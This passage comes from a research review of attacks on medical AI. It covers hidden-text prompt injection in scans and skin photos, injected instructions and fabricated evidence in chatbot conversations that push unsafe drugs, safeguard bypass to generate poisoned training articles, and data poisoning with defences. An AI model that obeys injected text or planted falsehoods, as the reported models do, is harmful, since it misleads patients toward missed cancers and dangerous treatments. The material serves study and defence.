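Detecting forged lesions is a separate problem because the altered area is so small. A CT slice has 512 × 512 pixels, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that one CT-GAN alteration may affect only 1/1024 of them. A detector that looks at the whole slice learns mostly from unaltered pixels. Their detector gives each small square of the slice a probability of forgery and combines the results into a heat map. A second model then evaluates the map, which also shows a radiologist where to look. Methods from photography transfer poorly to CT. Mirsky and colleagues tried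 one that recognises a camera's characteristic noise, but it failed because a CT scanner computes its images from many X-ray measurements.

Ali, Basha and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* that their detector reached an accuracy of 91.5% and an AUC of 0.80 on 1,378 real and altered brain MRI scans. The paper gives two different counts of the altered scans, 604 and 654, so these figures deserve some caution. Even if the accuracy figure is right, a detector that is wrong equally often on genuine scans will wrongly flag about 85 in every 1,000 of them, and in a hospital with few forgeries nearly all its alarms will be false.

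Detectors also become outdated as image generators change. In their review of earlier work, Ali and colleagues list a 2023 detector that did well on tumours made by GANs but failed on images from diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. A digital signature that the scanner attaches to each image works regardless of the forger's method, but hospitals seldom use one, for reasons covered in a later section.

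## Can hidden text in a medical image control what a model reports?

Words written into a picture can change what a VLM reports about it, even when they are too small or faint for a person to notice. This attack needs only a sentence, or sometimes a single word, whereas the faint noise described in the previous section has to be calculated pixel by pixel.

### Why a model follows words in a picture

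Most software keeps commands and data separate. If a patient types a database command into the surname box, a well-built program stores it as her surname. A language model receives instructions and information as a single sequence of tokens, so it has no such separation. Developers insert role tags to mark where each part begins, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these tags as the intended defence against prompt injection. But the tags are also tokens in that sequence. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such labels and warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

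The image encoder's output joins that sequence and carries the meaning of any words in the picture, which is useful when a patient photographs a lab report. But nothing firmly marks those words as content to examine rather than instructions to follow.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured this effect in encoders of the CLIP type, which place images and phrases in the same space of numbers. They added a false diagnosis to skin photographs and recorded the shift Δe in the encoder's output. They then calculated

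cos(Δe, g(p)) − average of cos(Δe, g(c)) over control phrases c

Here g(p) is the encoder's output for the false diagnosis as plain text, and cos is 1 when two shifts point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The team first corrected for a constant offset between images and text. A score above zero means the encoder's output for the picture has moved towards the meaning of the words. With BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder, the false diagnosis scored 0.37, while similar lettering with no diagnostic content scored only 0.04. Blurring and compression moved the output almost as far as the false diagnosis did, but in a nearly unrelated direction, with a score of 0.02.

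Resizing can defeat the attack by making the text too small. The effect rose sharply once the letters were between 6 and 10 pixels high at the encoder's input. In one example, the same lettering was 2.6 pixels high when software shrank the whole photograph, and 9.1 pixels high when it cropped the photograph to the lesion first.

### The 2025 cancer experiment

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) applied this attack to medical images. They used 18 pictures of obvious cancers that laboratory tests had confirmed: three each of liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy of the digestive tract, and tissue under a microscope.

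The researchers asked four models to describe each picture and fill in a template. The injected text was an instruction to name the organ but call it healthy. It appeared in the typed request, in the picture itself, or in another picture sent just before. The lettering in the pictures was plainly visible, almost the same shade as the background, or tiny.

A physician checked every answer. The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that did not report the cancer. The physician counted an answer as harmless if the model refused to give false information or wrote that it was leaving out findings as instructed.

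| Model | Missed without attack | Missed with attack | Published attack success rate | Found cancers lost (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

The study defines the attack success rate as the miss rate with the attack minus the miss rate without it. (The figure for Claude 3 Opus is two percentage points lower than this subtraction gives.) This understates the attack's effect, because the attack cannot hide a cancer that the model would have missed anyway. GPT-4o found 78% of the cancers in unaltered pictures. If it also missed the other 22% under attack, the attack hid 67 of every 78 cancers it would have found, or 86%. The last column shows this percentage for each model.

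Text in the request and text in the picture both worked well, though less so on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text in the preceding picture was less effective. Hiding the lettering with low contrast made little difference on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it reduced the miss rate from 69% to 14% on Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of cancers with no attack, so the faint text probably had no effect on it, perhaps because the model could not read it. If so, models that read better could be easier to attack with hidden lettering.

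An attacker can add hidden text to a medical image without access to the hospital's computers. Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension could alter a request on its way to the model, and that many hospitals receive scans from outside centres on unprotected discs.

They also tried three defences. The first added a sentence to the request reminding the model to meet the highest ethical standards. The second gave the image and the first answer to another copy of the model, which had to look for malicious content and then either repeat the answer or write its own. The third combined the two. The ethical reminder cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. These figures are the raw share of attempts in which the model reported no disease, so they are not comparable with the success rates in the table. None of the defences helped the other three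 models.

Eighteen images is a very small sample, and three of each kind are too few to show reliably whether CT is more vulnerable than ultrasound. The models saw only one slice of each CT or MRI scan, whereas a radiologist scrolls through the whole scan. The models were also poor at the task to begin with, recognising the organ in only 59% to 80% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all four.

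The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its design implies 648 attacks, the abstract gives 594, and the counts printed beside the miss rates add up to 509. Three of the four miss rates under attack are identical to those in the team's earlier preprint, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024), which used only nine liver pictures. The individual percentages may therefore be unreliable, but these discrepancies can't explain an effect this large.

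### Does the weakness persist in newer models?

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) compared injected text with faint noise, using the same design of 18 cancers in six kinds of image. Their abstract does not define attack success, so the rates are best compared with one another, not with those of Clusmann and colleagues.

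| Model | Injected text | Noise made on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 6% |
| MedGemma (medical) | 38% | 37% |

Text worked better than noise on all three commercial models when the attacker had no access to the model's internals. Noise worked best when the attacker had that access, known as white-box access, and it then succeeded more than 80% of the time on MedGemma. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that text attacks on general-purpose models also need far less computing power.

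In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up pictures of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles (*AI in Dermato-Oncology*, 2026). Adding the wrong diagnosis as one small word in a corner of the picture reduced accuracy from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9%. Putting the same word in the file's metadata (the hidden description stored with a picture) worked just as well. The team used the public chat websites, so it could not determine how the metadata reached the model.

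The models' answers included no sign that anything was wrong, and their stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. When asked the same question three times, each model gave conflicting answers in 15% to 25% of cases on unaltered pictures, but gave the same answer almost every time on altered ones. A patient who repeats the question to check the answer would therefore find the false one more convincing.

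Güler and colleagues call this a worst case, because the attacker always knew the true diagnosis and wrote the opposite. The models also started at only 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They were getting little information from the moles, so the false word had little to override.

Clear visual evidence seems to give models some protection against misleading text, but not enough to rely on. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, published in February 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues showed four models video clips of operations with visible bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate fell from 100% to 77% when a false status line on the screen reported no bleeding, and Qwen 2.5-VL's fell from 92% to 42%. A false line styled as an ordinary equipment reading had less effect on most of the models, but it fooled OpenAI's o4-mini-high as often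 as the more obvious line did.

The same team asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding. Under attack, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The intermediate assessments were also often wrong, which the researchers interpret as damage to perception and not just to the final decision. But a model might also write observations that fit the verdict on the screen, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

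Leading models therefore still had this weakness in the spring of 2026. Their developers have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for instance to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues (2024) asked five German institutes to check at least 100 recent cases each. On average, 18.1% of slides had pen marks, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

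The team then added correct or false handwritten labels to digital slides and gave them to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With a false label, all three models were wrong every time. With a correct label, they were right in 84% to 100% of cases, far more often than without one. A test that leaves such labels in place could make a model look highly accurate when it is only reading the label.

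Trusting a label can be reasonable, since a pathologist's note is usually right. The team therefore tested a much weaker clue, the logo of an invented prostate or ovarian cancer centre. A hospital may treat several cancers, so its logo should carry little weight compared with the tissue itself. When the logo named the wrong organ, the models identified the tumour's origin in at most 9% of cases, compared with 18% to 43% without a logo.

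### Which checks work

Telling the model to ignore the writing hardly helps. In the pen-mark study, every model scored below 7% on images with misleading labels, even when told to look only at the tissue. *Text Over Image* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models judged whether medical images were genuine. Adding a line to the accompanying record that named an AI editing tool cut accuracy on real images by 61.1% on average. That line is relevant evidence, but some models followed it completely. MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell from 97.6% to zero on one set of chest X-rays.

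Their alternative is to remove the text and compare the answers. A language model picks out any entry in the record that could settle the question alone, and the system replaces it with "Unknown" and asks again. If the answer changes, the entry was influencing the model, so the system relies on a separate reading of the image alone or, if that reading is uncertain, on the answer given without the entry. This restored accuracy to as much as 99.8% in cases where the text had changed the verdict. A high figure is partly to be expected, because removing the text in those cases tends to bring back the original answer. The method also requires separating the text from the image, which is harder when the words are in the pixels.

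A second opinion is of limited use if it comes from the same altered picture. Paul and colleagues built a skin-cancer assistant that produced two answers. One came from the labels of the five most similar photographs in a reference collection, and the other from a VLM that also received those photographs. A disagreement would raise an alarm. But when the only options are cancer and no cancer, two wrong answers always agree. The share of faulty cases that the alarm can catch is therefore

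R = (a + b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the share of cases in which only the photograph search is wrong, b the share in which only the VLM is wrong, and c the share in which both are. When the software searched with the whole photograph, the false text often became too small for the search to pick up, and R was 57%. When it cropped the photograph to the lesion first, the text stayed readable, both answers were wrong in 55% of all cases, and R fell to 29%. The two versions were almost equally accurate on clean photographs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. The experiment used two small open models, and the proportions may differ for larger ones.

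A program that looked for lettering without interpreting it did better, catching 83% of the altered photographs while flagging 5% of the clean ones. It would be less practical in pathology, where the German survey implies that about 12% of slides carry readable text for ordinary reasons. Masking all writing would avoid these false alarms, but on an X-ray it could also remove the marker that distinguishes the left side of the body from the right.

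## Can a medical chatbot be made to give dangerous advice?

An attacker can put false instructions or facts into a typed conversation as easily as into an image. In tests on commercial models from 2024 and 2025, this usually produced unsafe advice. But chatbots also give bad advice when nobody interferes, so the effect of an attack has to be measured against that baseline.

### How often triage chatbots err without an attacker

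The most widely reported test is of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, the chatbot had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set the correct answers.

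The chatbot underestimated the urgency of 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended care in 64.8% of the cases that needed none, but never a visit to an emergency department. It did better on cases of intermediate urgency, correctly assessing 93.0% of those that needed a visit within weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within 48 hours.

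All 64 emergency prompts described either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot identified the asthma patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it missed none of 128 emergencies. The 51.6% error rate therefore applies to two illnesses whose danger lies in how they may progress, and is a poor guide to emergencies in general. In a small British comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the health service's online symptom checker missed one.

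Comments from a friend or relative, such as saying the symptoms were nothing serious, also changed some answers. In cases where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, such comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Some comments were false alarms instead of false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the answers given after a comment stayed within the acceptable range. Where only one level was correct, the comments had no significant effect.

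Harmless text could also stop a safeguard from working. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis helpline when a user mentions suicide. For a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 runs that described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk.

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection" of how the chatbot performs in practice. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas in the study the chatbot had to give a verdict from a single message.

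*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that the format matters. The researchers gave the 60 cases, without the added comments or obstacles, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original exam-style prompt, then rewrote each case as a patient might put it and asked for either a prose answer or a single letter. Two language models graded the prose. The table shows how often the six models, run twice each, chose the emergency department in the four emergency cases. Where the two graders disagreed, it gives both counts.

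| Emergency case | Exam-style prompt | Patient's wording, prose answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with tests | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Urgency underestimated | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

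The prose answers were less alarming than the 50% figure alone would indicate. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders recorded this as care within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 cases, 60% of prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, but a single-message test doesn't let the patient reply.

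Format can also have the opposite effect. On an asthma case written by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 multiple-choice runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. These results show that no single error rate can serve as a baseline, so a study of attacks needs control runs with the same cases and format. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team did not test it and a change of format may alter the advice itself as well as its score.

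### Adding instructions to a patient's messages

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran such controls in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on 12 scenarios. Each was a scripted six-turn conversation: the patient's complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, a recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice.

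In the attacked runs, software added hidden instructions to the request for treatment at turn 3. The models could not reliably tell the added text from the patient's own words, for reasons given in the previous section. Each model went through each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 108 attacked and 108 control runs. An attack succeeded if the treatment recommended at turn 4 was unsafe or contraindicated (ruled out by the patient's condition).

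The researchers used two strategies. One tailored the added text to the patient's condition so that the treatment seemed reasonable for that person. They used it to promote red ginseng for conditions ranging from diabetes to rectal bleeding, and the opioid oxycodone for a cough. These treatments have at least weak evidence for some uses, which may be why the models' safeguards did not trigger.

The other strategy used fabricated evidence, such as a meta-analysis (a study that pools many earlier ones) or a guideline extract, attributed to a reputable source. The team reserved this strategy for more dangerous advice, including oxycodone for toothache, thalidomide (which causes severe birth defects) for nausea in pregnancy, and an opioid that can cause a toxic reaction with the patient's antidepressant.

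The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 runs, or 94.4%. Without an attack, the models gave unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 runs, or 3.7%.

| What the attacker promoted | Attacked runs | Unsafe at turn 4 | Still unsafe at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | 45 | 100% | 91% |
| Oxycodone | 36 | 92% | 50% |
| Drugs that harm a fetus | 18 | 83% | 61% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 9 | 100% | 56% |
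| All | 108 | 94.4% | 69.4% |

All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts and resisted three of the six attempts to make it promote oxycodone for a cough. The first strategy therefore worked in 60 of 63 runs, and the fabricated-evidence strategy worked in 42 of 45. The strategies promoted different treatments, so these counts are not enough to determine which is stronger.

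Asking whether a treatment is safe may not protect a careful patient from bad advice. In 69.4% of runs, the model still gave it at turn 6, just after the patient had asked that question. The rate was 86.1% on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 83.3% on GPT-4o mini and 38.9% on Claude 3 Haiku, whose lower figure is partly due to its refusals at turn 4. For opioids, the attack explains only part of the 50% in the table, because 27.8% of the unattacked conversations also included mildly inappropriate opioid advice by turn 6.

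The paper has some inconsistencies. Its methods list four high-harm scenarios and five extreme ones, which would make 36 and 45 attacked runs, but its results report 42 successes in 45 high-harm runs and 33 in 36 extreme ones. If the run counts in the methods are correct and each group had three failures, the success rates swap to 91.7% for high harm and 93.3% for extreme harm, which doesn't change the conclusion. The breakdown of the controls also lists only one unsafe answer, while the total is four, but both numbers are far below 102.

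The 108 attacked runs came from only 12 scenarios, which is a more important limit. Repeated runs of one script on one model tend to end the same way, so they provide less information than runs with 108 different patients would. The result is still strong evidence that these three models were easy to manipulate, but weak evidence about exactly how often an attack would work on other complaints and drugs.

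### Five runs on stronger models

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. This time, code simulating a compromised browser placed the hidden text before the patient's first message, and the conversation ran to turn 4. The attack succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the models recommended thalidomide in its five control runs. In the one failed attack, Claude began to follow the hidden text and then corrected itself.

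Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the true rate for GPT-5 were 48%, five successes in a row would happen about one time in 40 (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it runs from about 28% to 99%. The test therefore shows that leading models could be made to recommend a notoriously dangerous drug to a pregnant woman, but it cannot be used to rank them.

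Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide three times, while the attack on Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded four times out of five. This doesn't show that Claude models became easier to attack, because the team had also refined the attack and moved it to the start of the conversation. Either change could account for the difference.

### What an attacker inside the browser gains

Lee and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension could add the hidden text. But an extension that can change what the patient sends can often also change what the patient sees. The attacker could then replace the model's safe answer on the screen, which would work every time, on any model. If so, the experiment does little to show how much danger the model's weakness adds.

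This objection is largely right if the attacker has full control of the browser. Rewriting the screen would even have an advantage, because it happens after any safety checks on the company's servers, which advice written by the model must pass. Injection saves the attacker some work, since the model tailors the false advice to each patient and generates arguments for it when the patient asks questions. It also leaves the advice in the stored conversation, where the patient may find it again on another device. But these gains are modest, because an extension could call a second language model to write convincing replacements.

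The objection fails when an attacker can supply text but cannot change what appears on the screen. A chatbot may read a web page, a referral letter or a patient's record, and whoever wrote that document could have put instructions in it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of this on systems that search the web or process documents, but their own experiment added the text to the patient's message instead. A model may give less weight to instructions it finds in a document, so the 94.4% figure cannot be assumed to hold for poisoned letters or web pages.

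The test is still useful, however the text reaches the chatbot. A competent doctor would not recommend thalidomide for morning sickness just because a patient brought in an impressive article. A chatbot that does so is unsafe for a patient fooled by a fraudulent website, even if the patient's browser has not been compromised.

### False facts in place of instructions

An attacker may not need to give the model any instructions. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The six models they tested elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average.

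This is a looser measure than Lee's, because an explanation of an imaginary syndrome is false but does not necessarily include harmful advice. Such an explanation could still mislead a doctor who mistyped a term, or give a patient false confidence in a diagnosis from a dishonest clinic.

False treatment advice can harm patients more directly. A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, inserted one fabricated recommendation into real hospital discharge notes in a study published in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that one altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance. The team also tested health myths from Reddit. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted false statements more often when they sounded like a doctor's than when they came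 from social media. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but Science-Based Medicine gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

A medical chatbot can usually rely on a doctor's wording, because most discharge notes are right, and a model that treated every line of a patient's record as suspect would be useless. But anyone can imitate the style of a discharge note, so a service that accepts uploaded documents cannot treat clinical language as evidence of a document's source.

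A model may also accept a false premise even when it has the knowledge to reject it. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models illogical requests that misrepresented the relationship between equivalent drugs. The models complied in up to 100% of cases. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness. If they are right, adding medical knowledge to a model will not by itself fix the problem.

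### How far a warning helps

Omar and colleagues repeated their test with a short addition to the prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as one line reminding the model that the information provided might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, made no significant difference.

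The warning cut the average error rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half. One of the researchers describes it as cutting errors nearly in half, which slightly overstates the average improvement. The reduction is still good for a single added sentence, which an operator can easily put in the system prompt. Even with the warning, the models left more than four in ten invented details unchallenged.

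Chen and colleagues got better results on their narrower task. They explicitly allowed models to reject a request and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first. They also fine-tuned models on examples of illogical requests. With these measures, the models rejected nearly all such requests. The two studies likely differ because a model that has learned that two drugs are equivalent only has to be led to use that fact. It has no facts to recall about an invented disease, so it must infer from the unfamiliar name that the disease is probably not real.

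A warning could also lead a model to flag a rare but real disease as possibly invented. Omar and colleagues put an invented detail in every case, so their test cannot measure how often this happens.

A warning also may not hold up well against a determined attacker. Injected instructions can directly counter it, which the invented details in Omar's cases did not do. Lee and colleagues instead recommend layers of protection: checking the model's input, monitoring its output, and having other models verify its advice. They did not test any of these. Checking the output looks most promising for their worst scenarios, since a separate program could block any recommendation of thalidomide to a pregnant patient, however persuasive the evidence in the conversation. It would be less effective against recommendations of ginseng, because the product's name does not signal danger.

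### Would any of this happen in a clinic?

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tried to make medical language models err. They judged that only 11 used situations resembling real clinical use, and classed another three as mixed. They classed an earlier version of Lee's study and the study by Omar and colleagues as implausible because of "intentional misrepresentation".

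This criticism is fair if the aim is to learn how a model copes with the messiness of ordinary practice, but it has less force against security research. Chang and colleagues counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician might ask the same thing in routine work, and any deliberate attack fails that standard. The plausibility of an attack depends on whether someone could get the text to the model, would want to, and would end up harming a patient.

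By that test, Lee's ginseng scenario is more likely than the most shocking ones, which involve drugs such as thalidomide and oxycodone. Patients need a prescription for those drugs, so a pharmacist or doctor would normally have a chance to stop the advice from doing harm. A service that can prescribe would remove part of that protection, and a later section covers a test of one live service, Doctronic. Anyone can buy ginseng, its sellers have a motive to promote it, and the models recommended it in every attacked run. Someone with rectal bleeding who takes ginseng and puts off seeing a doctor could be seriously harmed without anyone suspecting an attack.

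The tests also used scripted patients, who never became suspicious, looked up the drug or asked a relative. The experiments lacked clinician oversight too, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The 94.4% figure is the rate at which models wrote unsafe advice, and people could follow that advice much less often.

### Resistance in the models of 2026

Developers have replaced every model in Lee's study, and published tests of medical injection on the newest ones are scarce. The broadest recent evidence comes from researchers at the technology company Cisco, who attacked 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, as SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reported in May. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time when limited to a single message, and between 7.9% and 88.3% when the attacker could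 continue the conversation. These attacks did not try to corrupt a patient's advice, so their success rates cannot be compared with Lee's.

The spread between models is the most useful part of this result for a clinic choosing a chatbot, because the choice could change its exposure many times over. But the models ranked differently in the single-message test than in the longer one, so a clinic whose patients hold long conversations should not rely on a single-message score.

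A low success rate offers less protection as the number of attempts grows. At 2.2%, an attacker who gets one chance at one patient will almost certainly fail. If a popular browser extension carried the same attack into 10,000 medical conversations, it would succeed in about 220. Someone who can keep trying in their own account, for instance to obtain a drug, would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

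## How much false text does it take to corrupt a medical language model?

The attacks in the previous section work one conversation at a time. An attacker who poisons a model's training data with false text can reach everyone who later asks about the subject, without access to the patient's browser or the model. The attacker may only need to put the text on a web page that a developer's software will collect. In the best-known medical experiment, false text had a measurable effect when it made up one token in 100,000.

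### How repeated text becomes an answer

Developers begin by pretraining a language model on a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text sometimes describes a drug as safe in pregnancy and sometimes as unsafe, and the false version makes up a share q of these statements. If the model gives the false version a probability of p, its average loss is

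−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The training loss is smallest when p = q, where p is the probability that the model makes the false claim and q is the fraction of relevant statements in the training text that make it. With f false statements and t true ones, q = f/(f + t). Training therefore pushes the model to repeat a claim about as often as the training text does, whether or not it is true.

Rare topics are easier to corrupt because t is small. If the web has a million true statements about a common condition, 2,000 false ones give q = 0.2%. If it has only 500 true statements about a rare condition, the same 2,000 false ones give q = 80%.

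In real models, the probability of a claim depends on related text as well as on how often the claim itself appears, so a model trained on a lot of pharmacology may give a low probability to a false claim about an obscure drug. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each appearance of a fact raises its probability a little, but the gain fades as training continues, which helps explain why models know rare topics poorly. *ADMIT* (2025) found a similar weakness in fact-checking systems that look up documents. Planted passages worked best where the model's own knowledge was weak or inconclusive.

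### The experiment on The Pile

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use for pretraining. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical papers, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl, a large copy of the open web that nobody checks for accuracy.

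The team chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that these 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, across about 4.5% of its documents. Depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most frequent topics, and specific drug names were among the rarest.

The team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and used it to write 150,000 false articles in 24 hours. The articles averaged 600 tokens and imitated research papers while contradicting accepted medical practice. One, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists 5,000 articles per topic and 50,000 per field, so the team must have attacked ten topics in each field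 and left the other ten as controls.

In the first round, the team trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One had no false articles added to its training data, and in the other six, false articles about one field made up 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens. Both amounts are large. At 1%, the model trained on 314 million false tokens, enough to repeat each of the field's 50,000 false articles about ten times.

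The researchers gave the models, none of which was a chatbot, short openings to continue, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". Clinicians then reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for potential harm, without knowing which model had written them. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the targeted topics and, TechSpot reports, on other medical subjects. They may have learned to imitate bad medical papers in general.

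The team then lowered the share of false text and limited the attack to vaccines. The smallest share that had a significant effect was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Amount at 0.001% |
|---|---|
| Training text | about 100 billion tokens |
| False text | 1 million tokens |
| False articles | 2,000 (about 1,500 pages) |
| Cost of generating them | $5 |

Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% rise in harmful content. This almost certainly means percentage points, or 48 more harmful passages in every 1,000. A relative increase of 4.8% would be too small to detect in a sample of hundreds unless most passages were already harmful, but TechSpot reports that just over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose.

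The result is good evidence that a small amount of false text can change what a small, unfinished model writes. It is much weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, which are far larger and have had extensive further training.

### Why the exam scores stayed the same

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on five medical tests, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. All five tests are multiple-choice, and they would miss the damage for several reasons.

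MedQA's English test has 1,273 questions, and few of them concern the poisoned subject. If 1% were about vaccines, a model that got all of those wrong would lose about one percentage point. Two clean training runs can easily differ by that much by chance.

Testing with a fixed list of options also hides partial damage. The team counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so if poisoning raised a false option from 5% to 30% while the true one stayed at 50%, the score would not change. But when a model writes freely, it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the false claim would appear much more often.

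The models would probably also have scored poorly on these exams without the false text. With 1.3 billion parameters and so little training, they were likely to guess many of the answers, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

General exams can also miss this kind of damage in larger models. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and tested it on 14,042 general exam questions. It scored only 0.31 percentage points below a model trained on the true statements, a difference that could be due to chance. To find the damage, a hospital has to test the specific claims an attacker might plant, and it usually can't know which ones those are.

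### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' defence leaves the model alone and checks what it writes. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. The check has five steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts each medical claim from the passage as a triplet made up of a subject, a relation and an object, for example "aspirin, may treat, headache".
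2. A small language model called MedCPT turns each term into a list of 768 numbers and finds the nearest term in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". Where an exact match exists, the software discards the looser ones.
3. The software looks for the whole triplet in the graph, which contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. A claim passes if it is there and fails if it isn't.
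4. If the claim contains a negation, the software reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no triplet in which aspirin treats that kind of stroke.
5. A failed claim flags the passage.

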